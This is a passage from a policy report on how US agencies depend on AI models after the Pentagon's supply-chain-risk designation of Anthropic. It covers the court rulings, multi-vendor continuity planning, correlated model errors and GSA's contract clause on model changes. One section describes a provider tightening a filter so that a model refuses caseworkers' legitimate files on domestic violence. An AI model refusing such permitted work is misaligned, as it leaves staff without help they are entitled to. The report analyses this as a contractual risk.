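Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She relied partly on the memo, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also held that the government should have given the company notice and a hearing first.

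Lin set the designation aside and said she would issue a permanent injunction. She also found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the General Services Administration, had unlawfully ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. The government won on a few points, including Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling does not require agencies to buy Claude, and they can still replace it for ordinary reasons. It also would not help an agency that wanted to keep using a model its provider had retired.

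### The D.C. Circuit ruling

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges in Washington said in April that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk under § 4713. At the May 19 hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's judgment at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25 they ruled for the government, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

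The result depends heavily on the verb "manipulate". Under the 2018 act, a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas read this to require no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On this reading, a company that trains a model to decline certain tasks is manipulating it. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, so Anthropic could be a supply chain risk under the 2018 act but not under § 3252.

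The reading is too broad. Every major provider trains its models to refuse some requests, so a Secretary could presumably designate any of these providers. Henderson argued that because "manipulate" appears in a list with words like "sabotage," it should cover only deceptive acts meant to subvert. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She added that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the record of what Congress said points to a different kind of threat.

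The majority required much less than Lin had on less intrusive measures. It was satisfied that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. It found any error in notice harmless because the department sent its materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on June 3. It also accepted that the need for speed justified giving the company a hearing afterward. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the department's continued use of Claude in a war for months, though the department may have wanted to stop contractors from building anything new on it.

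The two courts also disagree about why the government acted, and the difference in statutes doesn't explain this disagreement. Katsas found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin was mostly concerned with other speech, the company's public account of the dispute. Her reading fits Michael's memo better, since he listed that publicity among his reasons. But Michael also mentioned the refusal, and a court inclined to defer to the Secretary could treat it as sufficient reason.

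### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required.

A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. Vincent, in an October 2026 report on the brief, describes the group as bipartisan, though the best-known signers, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, all served Democratic presidents. The officials called the designation pretextual, noting that the department announced the penalty on social media before taking any formal step or writing any justification. They also argued that it was retaliation and a warning to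 other contractors.

Their most original point was that a lawful process would have included assessing the risk to the department of going without the two uses Anthropic had refused, mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The department has not explained why it should have mass domestic surveillance, or how it could lawfully use it. This bears on the assumption, in the second step of Michael's argument, that a limit stricter than the law must put the military at some disadvantage.

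The officials also warned that the ruling now governs the whole country, because Congress gave these cases to the D.C. Circuit alone. "No other court can revisit it," they wrote, though the Supreme Court could. The arguments that Vincent reports are about motive and procedure and do not address Katsas's point about future versions. The full court could agree with the officials about the process and still accept that a provider keeps some power over a model through each new release.

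Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it lets them stand. The court had not acted on the petition when he wrote on November 20. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit had kept the government's appeal of Lin's March order on hold since the spring to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

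## The Pentagon's move to several models as a continuity plan

While two courts considered whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, the department signed up the company's competitors. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes Emil Michael telling CNBC on May 1, 2026, "It's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner." Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon against losing one only if staff can move their work to another model in time and that model hasn't failed too.

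### What replaced the single model

On the day of Michael's remark, the Pentagon announced agreements to put more AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. This does not give an analyst eight models to choose from, because Michael described Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies, which supply the computing that other companies' models run on. It was also unclear in May whether all eight were permitted to operate on the classified networks yet, and the Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions about it.

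In remarks quoted by CSIS, Michael said the move was slow because the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and because connecting a model to a protected classified system takes far more work than running it on a public cloud.

Adding models took a long time even on unclassified networks. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for everyday work with AI, is open to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It launched in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join the portal (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and in June one of its officials expected this to happen in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). ChatGPT arrived on August 31, together with Grok, which the portal offers as Starshield AI.

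OpenAI waited 203 days to get on the portal, longer than the 181 days Hegseth originally gave the whole department to stop using Claude. The wait was this long even though OpenAI wanted to be on the portal and wasn't being asked to handle classified information there. That is discouraging for any agency that plans to find a fallback after losing its main model.

Meanwhile, the portal kept growing, reaching 1.3 million users by May and almost 1.7 million by July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. For six months after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon ran a service of that size on one company's models, while its leaders were saying they would never depend on one company again.

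### What users can switch between

GenAI.mil users can now ask Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok a question. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes this as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion." Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data, the highest level of unclassified work.

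Officials mostly describe choosing among the models as picking the right tool. One official who spoke to Nextgov liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and Michael likewise lists different strengths for each model. This is a sensible way to work, but it doesn't by itself create redundancy. A team that does all its searching with Gemini and has never tried another model for it still depends on one model for searching.

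The choice is much less clear on Maven, the classified platform where Claude did its most important work. Michael says Maven's users have tried both ChatGPT and Grok, and BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) also describes a move to more than one other model. But officials have not said whether an analyst can choose between them, or who would make the switch if one stopped working. Palantir's commercial customers choose from a catalog of models, but CSIS notes that the catalog is far shorter on classified networks. GenAI.mil cannot serve as Maven's backup because it is an unclassified portal, and analysts may not paste secret reports into it.

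An official described to Vincent the features that GenAI.mil lacks. The most important for continuity is a way for other software to call the portal. Without it, programs can't switch to another model when one fails, so each user has to notice the problem and move the work by hand.

The same official's complaint that users cannot build agents is puzzling, because the Department of War had announced in May that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the portal. The department may have been counting saved assistants with a few standing instructions, while the official may have wanted software that can act in other systems. If the department's count is right, it creates a new problem, because staff must have built all of those agents on Gemini, the only model on the portal at the time.

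### The steps of a continuity plan

A continuity plan describes how an organization will keep working when something it relies on stops. Federal guidance on such plans covers AI models only by implication. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, published its contingency planning guide for information systems in 2010, long before agencies used language models. NIST tells agencies to identify the work that depends on a system, decide how long they can do without it, choose a way to recover, and test it. This method works well for language models, but the recovery techniques fit less well because most of them restore the same system from a backup or at another site. An agency that uses a hosted model has no copy to restore, and its fallback will be a different model that gives different answers.

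The plan begins with a list of functions, such as "summarize a claim file," rather than products. A list of products would miss models inside contractors' software, and the Pentagon's contractors struggled to find such models in the summer of 2026. The benefits office would have to ask every supplier in writing whether its software contains one.

Next, for each function, the office sets the longest outage it could tolerate. The times below are illustrative.

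| Function | Longest tolerable outage | Fallback | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing claim files | 1 working day | A second provider's model | Caseworkers read the files, urgent claims first |
| Copying facts into the form | 3 working days | The same second model, with a check for empty fields | Caseworkers type them in |
| Drafting letters | 10 working days | Standard letters | Caseworkers fill in the standard letters |

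Setting the times first saves money, because the office learns that it does not need a second model for its letters. The same exercise would have alarmed the Pentagon. Mark Montgomery said the military could be ready for its next strike in under four hours, which suggests that the people reading intelligence reports could do without their model for a few hours at most. But Cameron Stanley said it would take more than a month to start replacing that model.

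A fallback has to be ready to use when the main model becomes unavailable. That requires a signed contract, security approval, prompts already rewritten for the second model, and enough capacity for all 200 caseworkers to switch at once. Capacity may be scarce because when a large provider goes down, many of its other customers will turn to the same few competitors. The office also needs to know how good the fallback is, so it should run the same past claims through both models, have people grade the results, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

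The agency should then rehearse the switch. On an ordinary afternoon, a manager turns off the main model without warning the caseworkers and records how long they take to notice, who decides to switch, and how long it takes to get the first usable summary. The rehearsal will expose faults that would prevent the switch, like an expired password or a form that rejects the second model's dates.

The Pentagon has not described any such rehearsal. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that dropping Claude had not hampered operations. Belfiore points out that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor. Even if he is right, the department made the change over months while the old model kept running, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a model failed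 without warning.

The last part of the plan is keeping people able to do the work without any model, which is getting harder. One Pentagon official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once. It is reasonable to force people to learn a new skill, as the official wants to do, but nobody has issued the opposite rule, that staff must sometimes do the work without AI.

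For some functions, the military can no longer fall back on manual work, because it can't keep enough people in reserve. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Losing only the language model would be less drastic, because most of Maven would keep working. CSIS quotes an anonymous official who credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from software that recognizes objects in images. On that estimate, Maven would work at about a fifth of its usual speed without its language model, and the plan should specify which targets analysts would then stop examining.

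### How much of the work carries over

A day after the President's order, the research firm Gartner issued advice for companies that use AI. *First Take* (Connaughton, Karalis and colleagues, 2026) recommends a gateway, which is software that receives requests from all of an organization's programs and forwards them to whichever model the organization has chosen. The organization can then switch models by changing one setting. The paper also recommends evaluating several models and writing contracts that let a customer leave at once, without penalty, if the government restricts the supplier. Such a clause would save the customer money but wouldn't keep its work running.

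A gateway solves the easy part of switching models, which is delivering the old prompt to the new model. The new model may still respond differently. Palantir has long advertised its software as able to work with many models, yet people familiar with Maven told Reuters in March that parts of it needed rebuilding. Both can be true, because Palantir was advertising connections to models, while the rebuilding involved prompts and workflows. The code changes in *When the Model Retires* show a similar pattern. Programs whose model called other tools needed far more new code than those that only sent prompts.

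Agents are probably harder to move than prompts, because an agent takes many steps and a small difference in an early step affects every later one. Scientific American expected the users with the most customized workflows to suffer most from the loss of Claude, but nobody has published a test of the same military agents on two models.

Some useful features of GenAI.mil may make units dependent on one supplier again. ChatGPT on the portal lets staff build custom GPTs, saved versions of the chatbot with their own instructions, for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms. Grok has "reusable playbooks that capture and scale institutional knowledge." A unit that stores its routines in Grok's playbooks will presumably have to rewrite them for ChatGPT. The simplest precaution is to keep the instructions, with a few dozen worked examples of good output, in an ordinary document outside all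 three products.

### Outages with a shared cause

Suppose the benefits office has two services, each down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down 1 percent of 1 percent of the time, which is 0.01 percent, or about 53 minutes a year. That seems like a strong reason to buy a second service.

Now suppose that half of each service's downtime has a cause that affects both, such as a failure at a cloud company they both use. Shared failures then take out both services 0.5 percent of the time. The other failures are independent and overlap only 0.0025 percent of the time (0.5 percent of 0.5 percent). Both services are therefore down about 0.5 percent of the time, or 44 hours a year, which is fifty times as long as if all failures were independent.

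If each of two services is down for a fraction p of the time, and a share s of that downtime has a common cause, both are down at once for about sp + ((1 − s)p)² of the time. As s grows, the first term soon becomes much larger than the second. Adding a third service would not reduce that first term if the common cause affects the third service too.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both of two services down, per year | All of three services down, per year |
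|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 10% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours | 43.8 hours |

So the office would gain more from finding out what its two services both depend on than from buying a third. Two providers may rent computers from the same cloud company, or an integrator may route both models through one piece of its own software. A gateway is another shared dependency, because no request reaches any model when it fails. On GenAI.mil, all three models sit behind one portal, so someone who can't log in can't use any of them.

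AI companies can't reach the copies of their models on classified networks, so a breakdown at OpenAI's own data centers should not affect a model on a Pentagon network. Having several suppliers there mainly protects the Pentagon if one is excluded, refuses to supply the next version, or falls behind. But a new argument over surveillance could involve two or three suppliers at once. All eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use", yet OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and then added limits on surveillance when its staff and the public objected, according to Scientific American.

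The arithmetic above also assumes that switching takes no time. If the 88 hours consist of 88 one-hour outages, and caseworkers need half an hour to notice each one and switch models, they lose 44 hours a year even when the failures are fully independent. The office would lose the same amount of time if switching were instant but the models shared half their downtime. It could probably fix slow switching more cheaply than shared downtime, by rehearsing the switch.

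### Models that make the same mistakes

A fallback can also run normally but give the same wrong answer as the model it replaced. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The study used two existing collections of answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The collection from the AI platform Hugging Face covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the one from Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions.

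Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would match a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair matched 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on nearly every Helm question that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the two.

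Buying from different companies only slightly reduces the chance that two models make the same mistake. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that when two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer just 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a maker or an underlying architecture had larger effects, roughly 7 and 8 points. Accuracy had a larger effect than company on Helm, where more accurate models matched more often. The regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74 percent of the time when both were wrong. This complicates continuity planning because an agency naturally picks its fallback from among the most accurate models, whose errors are the most alike.

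The study is limited because it tested models from 2025 or earlier on exam questions, not on intelligence reports or claim files. Some of the matches may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the correct answer would then count as sharing an error. An agency also cannot use the 60 percent figure to work out how often both models will be wrong.

A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to office work. They had 20 models rate 60 resumes against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a model drawn at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Part of the gap exists because some people are a poor fit for a job, but the 20 screenings were still far from independent.

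This affects the "second opinion" that GenAI.mil offers. Lauren Kahn told DefenseScoop that users can compare several models' answers, accuracy and speed, and so learn that the systems do not all work the same way. She is probably right that this makes people less trusting, and a disagreement between two models is a useful warning. But agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems. If the Helm figure held for a caseworker's questions, comparing two answers would give no warning in 60 percent of the cases where both were wrong.

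An office testing its fallback model needs people to grade at least some of the test claims, even though they are slower than a model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

### What a second provider costs

The benefits office can reuse its figures for switching costs to decide whether a fallback is worth the money. Preparing a second model in advance requires the same retesting, rewriting and security approval as a forced switch, which cost $178,400 in total, or $44,600 a year over four years. Retesting the second model once a year adds $60,000. Two rehearsals a year, each taking an hour of every caseworker's time, add $24,000. The total is $128,600 a year before any fee to the second provider.

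Suppose a caseworker loses two hours of an eight-hour day without the model. If the main service is down 1 percent of the time, the outages cost the office about $60,000 a year. A fallback that is also down for half of that time would save $30,000. Short outages alone don't justify a second provider.

A sudden withdrawal might justify a fallback. The office would need 21 weeks to get a new model into service, and at two hours a day those weeks would cost about $2.5 million. A fallback that prevented this loss would pay for itself if the office expected to lose its model without notice more than about once in 25 years. Before February 2026, many agencies could reasonably have thought the risk was lower than that, but this is harder to believe now. Ordinary retirements, which the calculation leaves out, would strengthen the case for a fallback.

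A third provider would cost about as much again and would help only if the office lost the first two at the same time. An office of 200 people should probably stop at two and spend the difference on rehearsals. The Pentagon has more reason to keep three or more, because it wants the best model available as well as a spare, and Michael expects a different company to lead every month. But the department can use each additional model as a fallback only after it has approved and tested that model and rewritten its prompts for it.

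## The GSA contract clause on notice of model changes

An office with a single approved model depends heavily on how much warning it gets before that model changes. Until the fall of 2026, the provider's policies and whatever the agency had negotiated mostly determined how much warning it got. On October 19, 2026, a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, took effect. Most of the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, protects government data, but it also sets out what a contractor must do when it replaces a model or when the model gets worse.

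### A class deviation and the contracts it covers

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets its staff depart from the published buying rules for a whole category of contracts before GSA formally rewrites them. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's buyers may use a deviation's new wording at once and must use it from the effective date. The deviation then lasts until GSA either rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GSA announced the final version of the clause on September 28, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, so buyers had three weeks in which it was optional. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment should follow, but GSA has given no dates for it. In the meantime, GSA could withdraw the clause about as easily as it issued it.

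The clause does not automatically apply to contracts that agencies have already signed. The contracting officer, who signs for the government, may add it to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor must get something in return. GSA planned to add the clause more quickly to the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing catalog of contracts that agencies across the government order from. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA scheduled an update to the whole catalog, including the new clause, for November 6.

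According to Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an agent, or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. A contractor that uses a chatbot only inside its own business is exempt. GSA's deviations apply only to GSA's own purchasing, so the clause does not cover the Pentagon's direct agreements with eight AI suppliers. The benefits office would have these rights if it ordered its model from GSA's catalog under a contract that includes the clause.

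### From OMB's memos to a first draft

The clause grew out of instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and buy. In its April 2025 memo M-25-22, OMB told agencies how to buy AI and warned them against becoming locked in to one vendor. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* connects the memo to the clause's ban on training models with government data. In July 2025 an executive order told agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and that December OMB explained in memo M-26-04 how to put those principles into contracts.

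GSA began circulating a draft of the clause in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and released another on March 6, a week after the President ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) presents the March draft as following "the government's very public breakup with Anthropic". The clause cannot have originated in that dispute, since GSA had started earlier, but parts of the March text closely resemble what the Pentagon had demanded. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a license to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing a request because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies".

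GSA limited the ban on refusals by adding that nobody would have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A provider would therefore have had to remove refusals that came from a filter or a system prompt, but apparently could have kept those trained into the weights. A caseworker looking at a refused request could not tell which kind of refusal it was.

### What changed between March and the final text

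Contractors objected strongly enough that GSA postponed the clause. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported on March 26 that GSA had extended the comment period to April 3. GSA released a revised draft on June 17 and, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), asked for comments by August 3. It received more than 75 comments over the summer.

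| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's license | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Limited to the scope of the contract | Apparently as in June |
| Refusals based on company policy | Banned | Ban dropped | Apparently no ban |
| Contractor's duty for other companies | Responsible for their compliance | Due diligence over them | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors |
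| Who else must comply | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Companies in certain roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | Contractor pays if it broke the "unbiased AI principles" | Capped, with notice and time to fix the problem first | Capped at 25% of the order |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | "At any time" |

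The final column relies mainly on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Will does not mention the license or refusals among the changes since June, so GSA presumably kept its June position on both. The position on the license comes from Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), and the end of the ban on refusals comes from an earlier Wiley alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the cap on liability and the chance to fix problems.

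GSA had dropped its civilian version of the "all lawful uses" requirement by June, while the Pentagon was still in court defending its exclusion of a company that had refused the same demand. GSA's reason was probably commercial, since it buys from hundreds of companies that resell other companies' models, and most of them could not have promised that a model would never refuse a request.

GSA revised the duties on model changes much less. The March draft already had the final text's 30-day and 15-day test periods and its seven-day deadline for reporting a decline. ACT, an association of small technology firms, objected to the wording in August. Its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to replace the absolute language about a "material change" with a standard based on risk. GSA kept the term and added a second condition. The final text covers a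 "material change that materially increases" bias in the model's output, among other harms, so contractors can argue that a change was too small to report either because it was not material or because it did not materially increase the harm.

### The objection about control

The contractors' main complaint was that GSA wanted to hold them responsible for models they do not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors integrate or use someone else's model. BSA, the trade association for business software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to model developers because service providers would probably be unable to comply. These groups had an obvious interest in lighter duties, but they were right on this point, because an integrator that can quickly rewrite its own prompts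 still can't keep a retired model running on another company's servers.

GSA relaxed its requirements for contractors in stages, from full responsibility in March to "best efforts" in September. In between, the June draft required contractors to exercise due diligence over their model suppliers (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule altogether (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026), and the Alliance for Digital Innovation still thinks that parts of the final text could keep technology companies out of the government market.

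Nvidia won a change in who must comply. Bruce Andrews, its head of external affairs, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and the final clause binds only subcontractors that handle government data. This makes sense for privacy, because a company that never sees the data can't leak it, but it works badly for model changes, because a model's author decides when to retire it and what the next version will be like.

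Suppose an integrator runs Claude for a government office on Amazon's Bedrock service, where AWS keeps the models in accounts that their developers cannot access. Anthropic would handle no government data, so it would not count as a subcontractor, and the integrator would have no duty to pass the clause on to it. If the integrator calls Anthropic's own service instead, Anthropic's machines process the office's files, and the integrator would probably have to pass the clause on. The office uses the same model and depends on it equally in both cases.

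The Professional Services Council (2026), which represents government contractors, had asked for relief for the developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers may not know that an integrator is using their model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies worried that the draft would shut out open-source AI. GSA exempted fully open models, whose makers also publish their code and data, from having the rules on foreign control passed down to them, but it did not exempt models released with only their weights. The council also wanted the clause phased in, but it took effect 21 days after it was announced.

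### Access to the successor

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the duty in paragraph (i) of the final clause. Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation. The agency should have at least 30 calendar days to evaluate a major version and 15 to evaluate a minor one.

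Access to the old and new models at the same time matters more than notice alone, because the benefits office can then give both the same claim files and compare their answers. Zava would also compare failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task.

Thirty calendar days is tight but workable for the office's retest of 1,000 old claims. The grading takes 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for six people over the roughly 21 working days in that period. In 15 days it would take about twelve people, and a small office would probably test fewer claims instead.

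### Notice that a model has got worse

Contractors must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias in the output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrades the model's performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects found. This is the part of the clause that covers behavioral updates, since it applies even when the model keeps its name.

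The clause is weaker for an office whose model has become too cautious. If a provider tightens a filter and the model then refuses files describing domestic violence, the provider has strengthened a guardrail. The office would have to argue that the refusals "degrade performance". They plainly do for a caseworker, but the provider might call the change a safety improvement and report nothing. The March draft at least banned such refusals.

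Wiley notes that contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. That is shorter than the deadline for reporting that the model has started fabricating information.

### Retirements that the contractor does not control

When another company controls a model's retirement, the contractor's duty is much lighter. According to Zava, the contractor must notify the agency within five business days of receiving that company's notice and make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available. The 30-day minimum does not apply in the same way, because a contractor that integrates another company's model cannot guarantee it.

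This exception probably covers most government use of frontier models through integrators. It is also a fair response to the contractors' complaint about control, since any integrator can pass on a notice.

### The government's own tests and its right to suspend

The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system "as deployed and configured" for its users. These benchmarks test everything the caseworker uses, including the filters and the integrator's prompts, so they can catch a change in either that a test of the bare model would miss. The agency also doesn't have to wait for its contractor to notice a problem. It could run the same 200 claims every Sunday night and look for a drop in the score, although it would need some statistics to tell a real decline from ordinary variation between runs.

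GSA softened this right slightly. The March draft required the contractor to provide tools and interfaces for automated testing, but the final text requires only best efforts to do so. Under the March draft, the government also owned its benchmarks and did not have to disclose them. Keeping the questions secret stops a provider from training a model to pass them, but it also makes a bad score harder to contest.

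The government can use these tests to assess bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that she does not know exactly what the last phrase means and worries that officials could use it to drop a company over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version still leaves some room for political misuse, but less than the drafts did.

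The right to suspend use "at any time" makes this worry more serious, because the final wording no longer requires a performance problem. The right mainly helps agencies with a fallback ready and does little for a dependent one. If the benefits office suspended its only model, it would penalize the contractor, but its own caseworkers would have to read every file.

### A retirement that reaches the agency through an integrator

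A real retirement shows how these duties work together. Zava records that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic notified developers that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement. Suppose the benefits office uses this version inside an integrator's product, the contract already includes the clause, and the integrator needs until November 2 to rebuild its prompts and tools for the new model.

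| Date | Event | Days before the old model stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, September 30 | Anthropic notifies its customers, including the integrator | 61 |
| Wednesday, October 7 | The integrator's last day to tell the office | 54 |
| Monday, November 2 | The office can start testing the rebuilt product | 28 |
| Monday, November 30 | The old model stops | 0 |
| Monday, February 1, 2027 | Security approval ends, if it began on November 2 and takes 13 weeks | 63 days after |

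The office gets 28 days for testing. Weekends and two federal holidays reduce that to 18 working days, so it would need seven people grading full time. Even though everyone has complied with the clause, the office would then have to work by hand for nine weeks or use a model that its own security staff have not approved.

The five-business-day deadline hardly affects how long the office can test. The office's testing time is the provider's notice period minus the time the integrator needs to rebuild its product, here 61 − 33 = 28 days. Learning of the change on October 1 rather than October 7 would help the office line up graders and warn its managers, but it still couldn't test until the integrator had finished rebuilding. Before signing the contract, the office should therefore ask an integrator how long its last change of model took.

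Buying directly from Anthropic would have given the office up to 61 days, if the new model was available from the start. A 13-week approval that began on September 30 would still have finished on December 30, a month late.

Notice can take longer to reach the office when it passes through more companies. If a reseller holds the government contract, the integrator is its subcontractor, and each takes its full five business days to give notice, the office might not hear until October 15, not counting the federal holiday on October 12.

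The clause also doesn't make clear when the contractor's five days begin if the integrator gets its model from a cloud company. They start when the contractor receives the provider's notice, but Anthropic leaves cloud customers to look up the dates, and a contractor could dispute whether AWS's own notices count. Counting the five days from when the provider publishes the date would avoid that dispute.

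A vendor can also retire its testing tools. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, a service for testing models, to shut down on the same date, November 30. An agency that kept its benchmarks there would have to move them during the weeks when it most needed to run them.

### What "reasonable efforts" leaves open

Zava reads "reasonable efforts" as less than a guarantee of access, which seems right. Suppose the provider wants to use the old model's chips for its new one and allows only ten days of overlap. If the integrator asks for 30 days and the provider declines, the integrator has probably made a reasonable effort. Even if an agency could prove otherwise, it would win its case long after the old model was gone, and no court could restore the chance to compare the two models.

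GSA could have required the old model to stay in service until the successor had been available for 30 days. Only a company that controls the servers can promise that, which is presumably why GSA did not require it of everyone. But GSA could have required it of providers that sell directly to the government and kept the softer wording for integrators, since the final text already treats the two groups differently on notice of retirement.

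### Major and minor versions

The length of the test period depends on whether the new version is major or minor, but the March draft defined neither term, and Wiley's list of new definitions in the final text includes neither. Whether a release counts as major will probably depend on how the provider numbers it. A provider can call almost any release 5.3 instead of 6, which would halve the agency's test period.

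Version numbers are also a poor guide to what an update will break. The benefits office needs the new model to fill in every field of its electronic form, and a model can fail at that after an update its maker considers minor. The move from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 looks major by its number but might change nothing important for the office. A better rule would make 30 days' notice the default and let the agency agree to 15 once its own tests show that the new version behaves much like the old one.

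### Notice after the change

The seven-day notice always comes after the problem has begun, because the deadline runs from the day the contractor identifies it. Suppose a provider changes a filter on Saturday, November 7. The integrator notices on November 16 that summaries have become worse and reports this on November 23, the last day allowed. If each of the office's 200 caseworkers summarizes five files a day, the office has by then produced 9,000 summaries with a degraded model, and someone has to decide which claims to reopen.

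Some of this delay is reasonable. Nobody can report a side effect before discovering it, and a provider may need to close a security hole within hours. An agency warned before every small adjustment would soon stop reading the warnings. But providers could describe planned changes, such as a new system prompt or a stricter filter, before making them.

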